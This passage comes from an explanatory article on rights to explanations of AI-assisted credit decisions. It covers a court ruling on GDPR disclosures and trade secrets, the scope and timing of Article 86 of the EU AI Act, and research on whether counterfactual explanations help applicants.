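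The judgment is less favourable to explanations that show past customers. Their records are personal data, as are the other people's scores that an expert in the case wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose so that its explanation could be checked. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal protected data about others or a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. A counterfactual avoids the problem of other people's data only if the bank computes a hypothetical applicant instead of looking up a real one.

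The law may still change. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a position for negotiating amendments to the GDPR.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

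Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a loan officer's decision to refuse an applicant after considering a model's recommendation. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which makes it mainly a supplement to the GDPR. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this restriction will probably limit Article 86's practical effect.

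It is unclear whether Article 86 applies in December 2026. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex in July, did not postpone Article 86. But it did postpone until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit models as high-risk, along with most of the attached duties. Article 86 therefore seems to apply already, even though the classification it depends on does not yet apply.

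The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, this rule would exempt a private bank's current loan model from Article 86 as long as the bank didn't significantly change its design. Applicants refused automatically by that model would still have the GDPR right.

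### When a lawful explanation doesn't help

A bank could probably meet its duty under the GDPR by listing the data it used and stating truthfully, in plain language, that a higher income would have changed the result. The judgment doesn't require it to test whether applicants understand the model better afterwards. In the house price experiment, single counterfactuals didn't significantly improve people's estimates or their ability to predict the AI's output. This shows that a clear and true statement may teach people little, but not that it would be useless to an applicant, because the task didn't involve contesting a decision.

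BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, warns in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without guidelines Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation". It wants explanations to help people recognise violations of the law, such as the use of biased data or a lack of human oversight. A counterfactual might show that a decision depended on race, but it can't show whether anyone supervised the system.

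An explanation can also improve understanding without satisfying the law. Suppose the bank gave applicants a tool that showed the model's decision for any income, savings and debts they entered. With practice, they might learn to predict the model well, as players did in the Alien Zoo. But the tool would not explain an applicant's earlier refusal if it didn't show which of their own data the bank had used, or if the bank had since replaced the model.

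Researchers could test more directly whether an explanation helps people exercise their rights. They could give participants loan files, some with a wrong entry that caused the refusal, and compare how many errors participants find with a counterfactual, with a list of the data used, with both, or with neither. The files would need to include correct refusals, because an explanation could lead participants to contest every decision, and they would then catch all the errors without having learned to recognise them.
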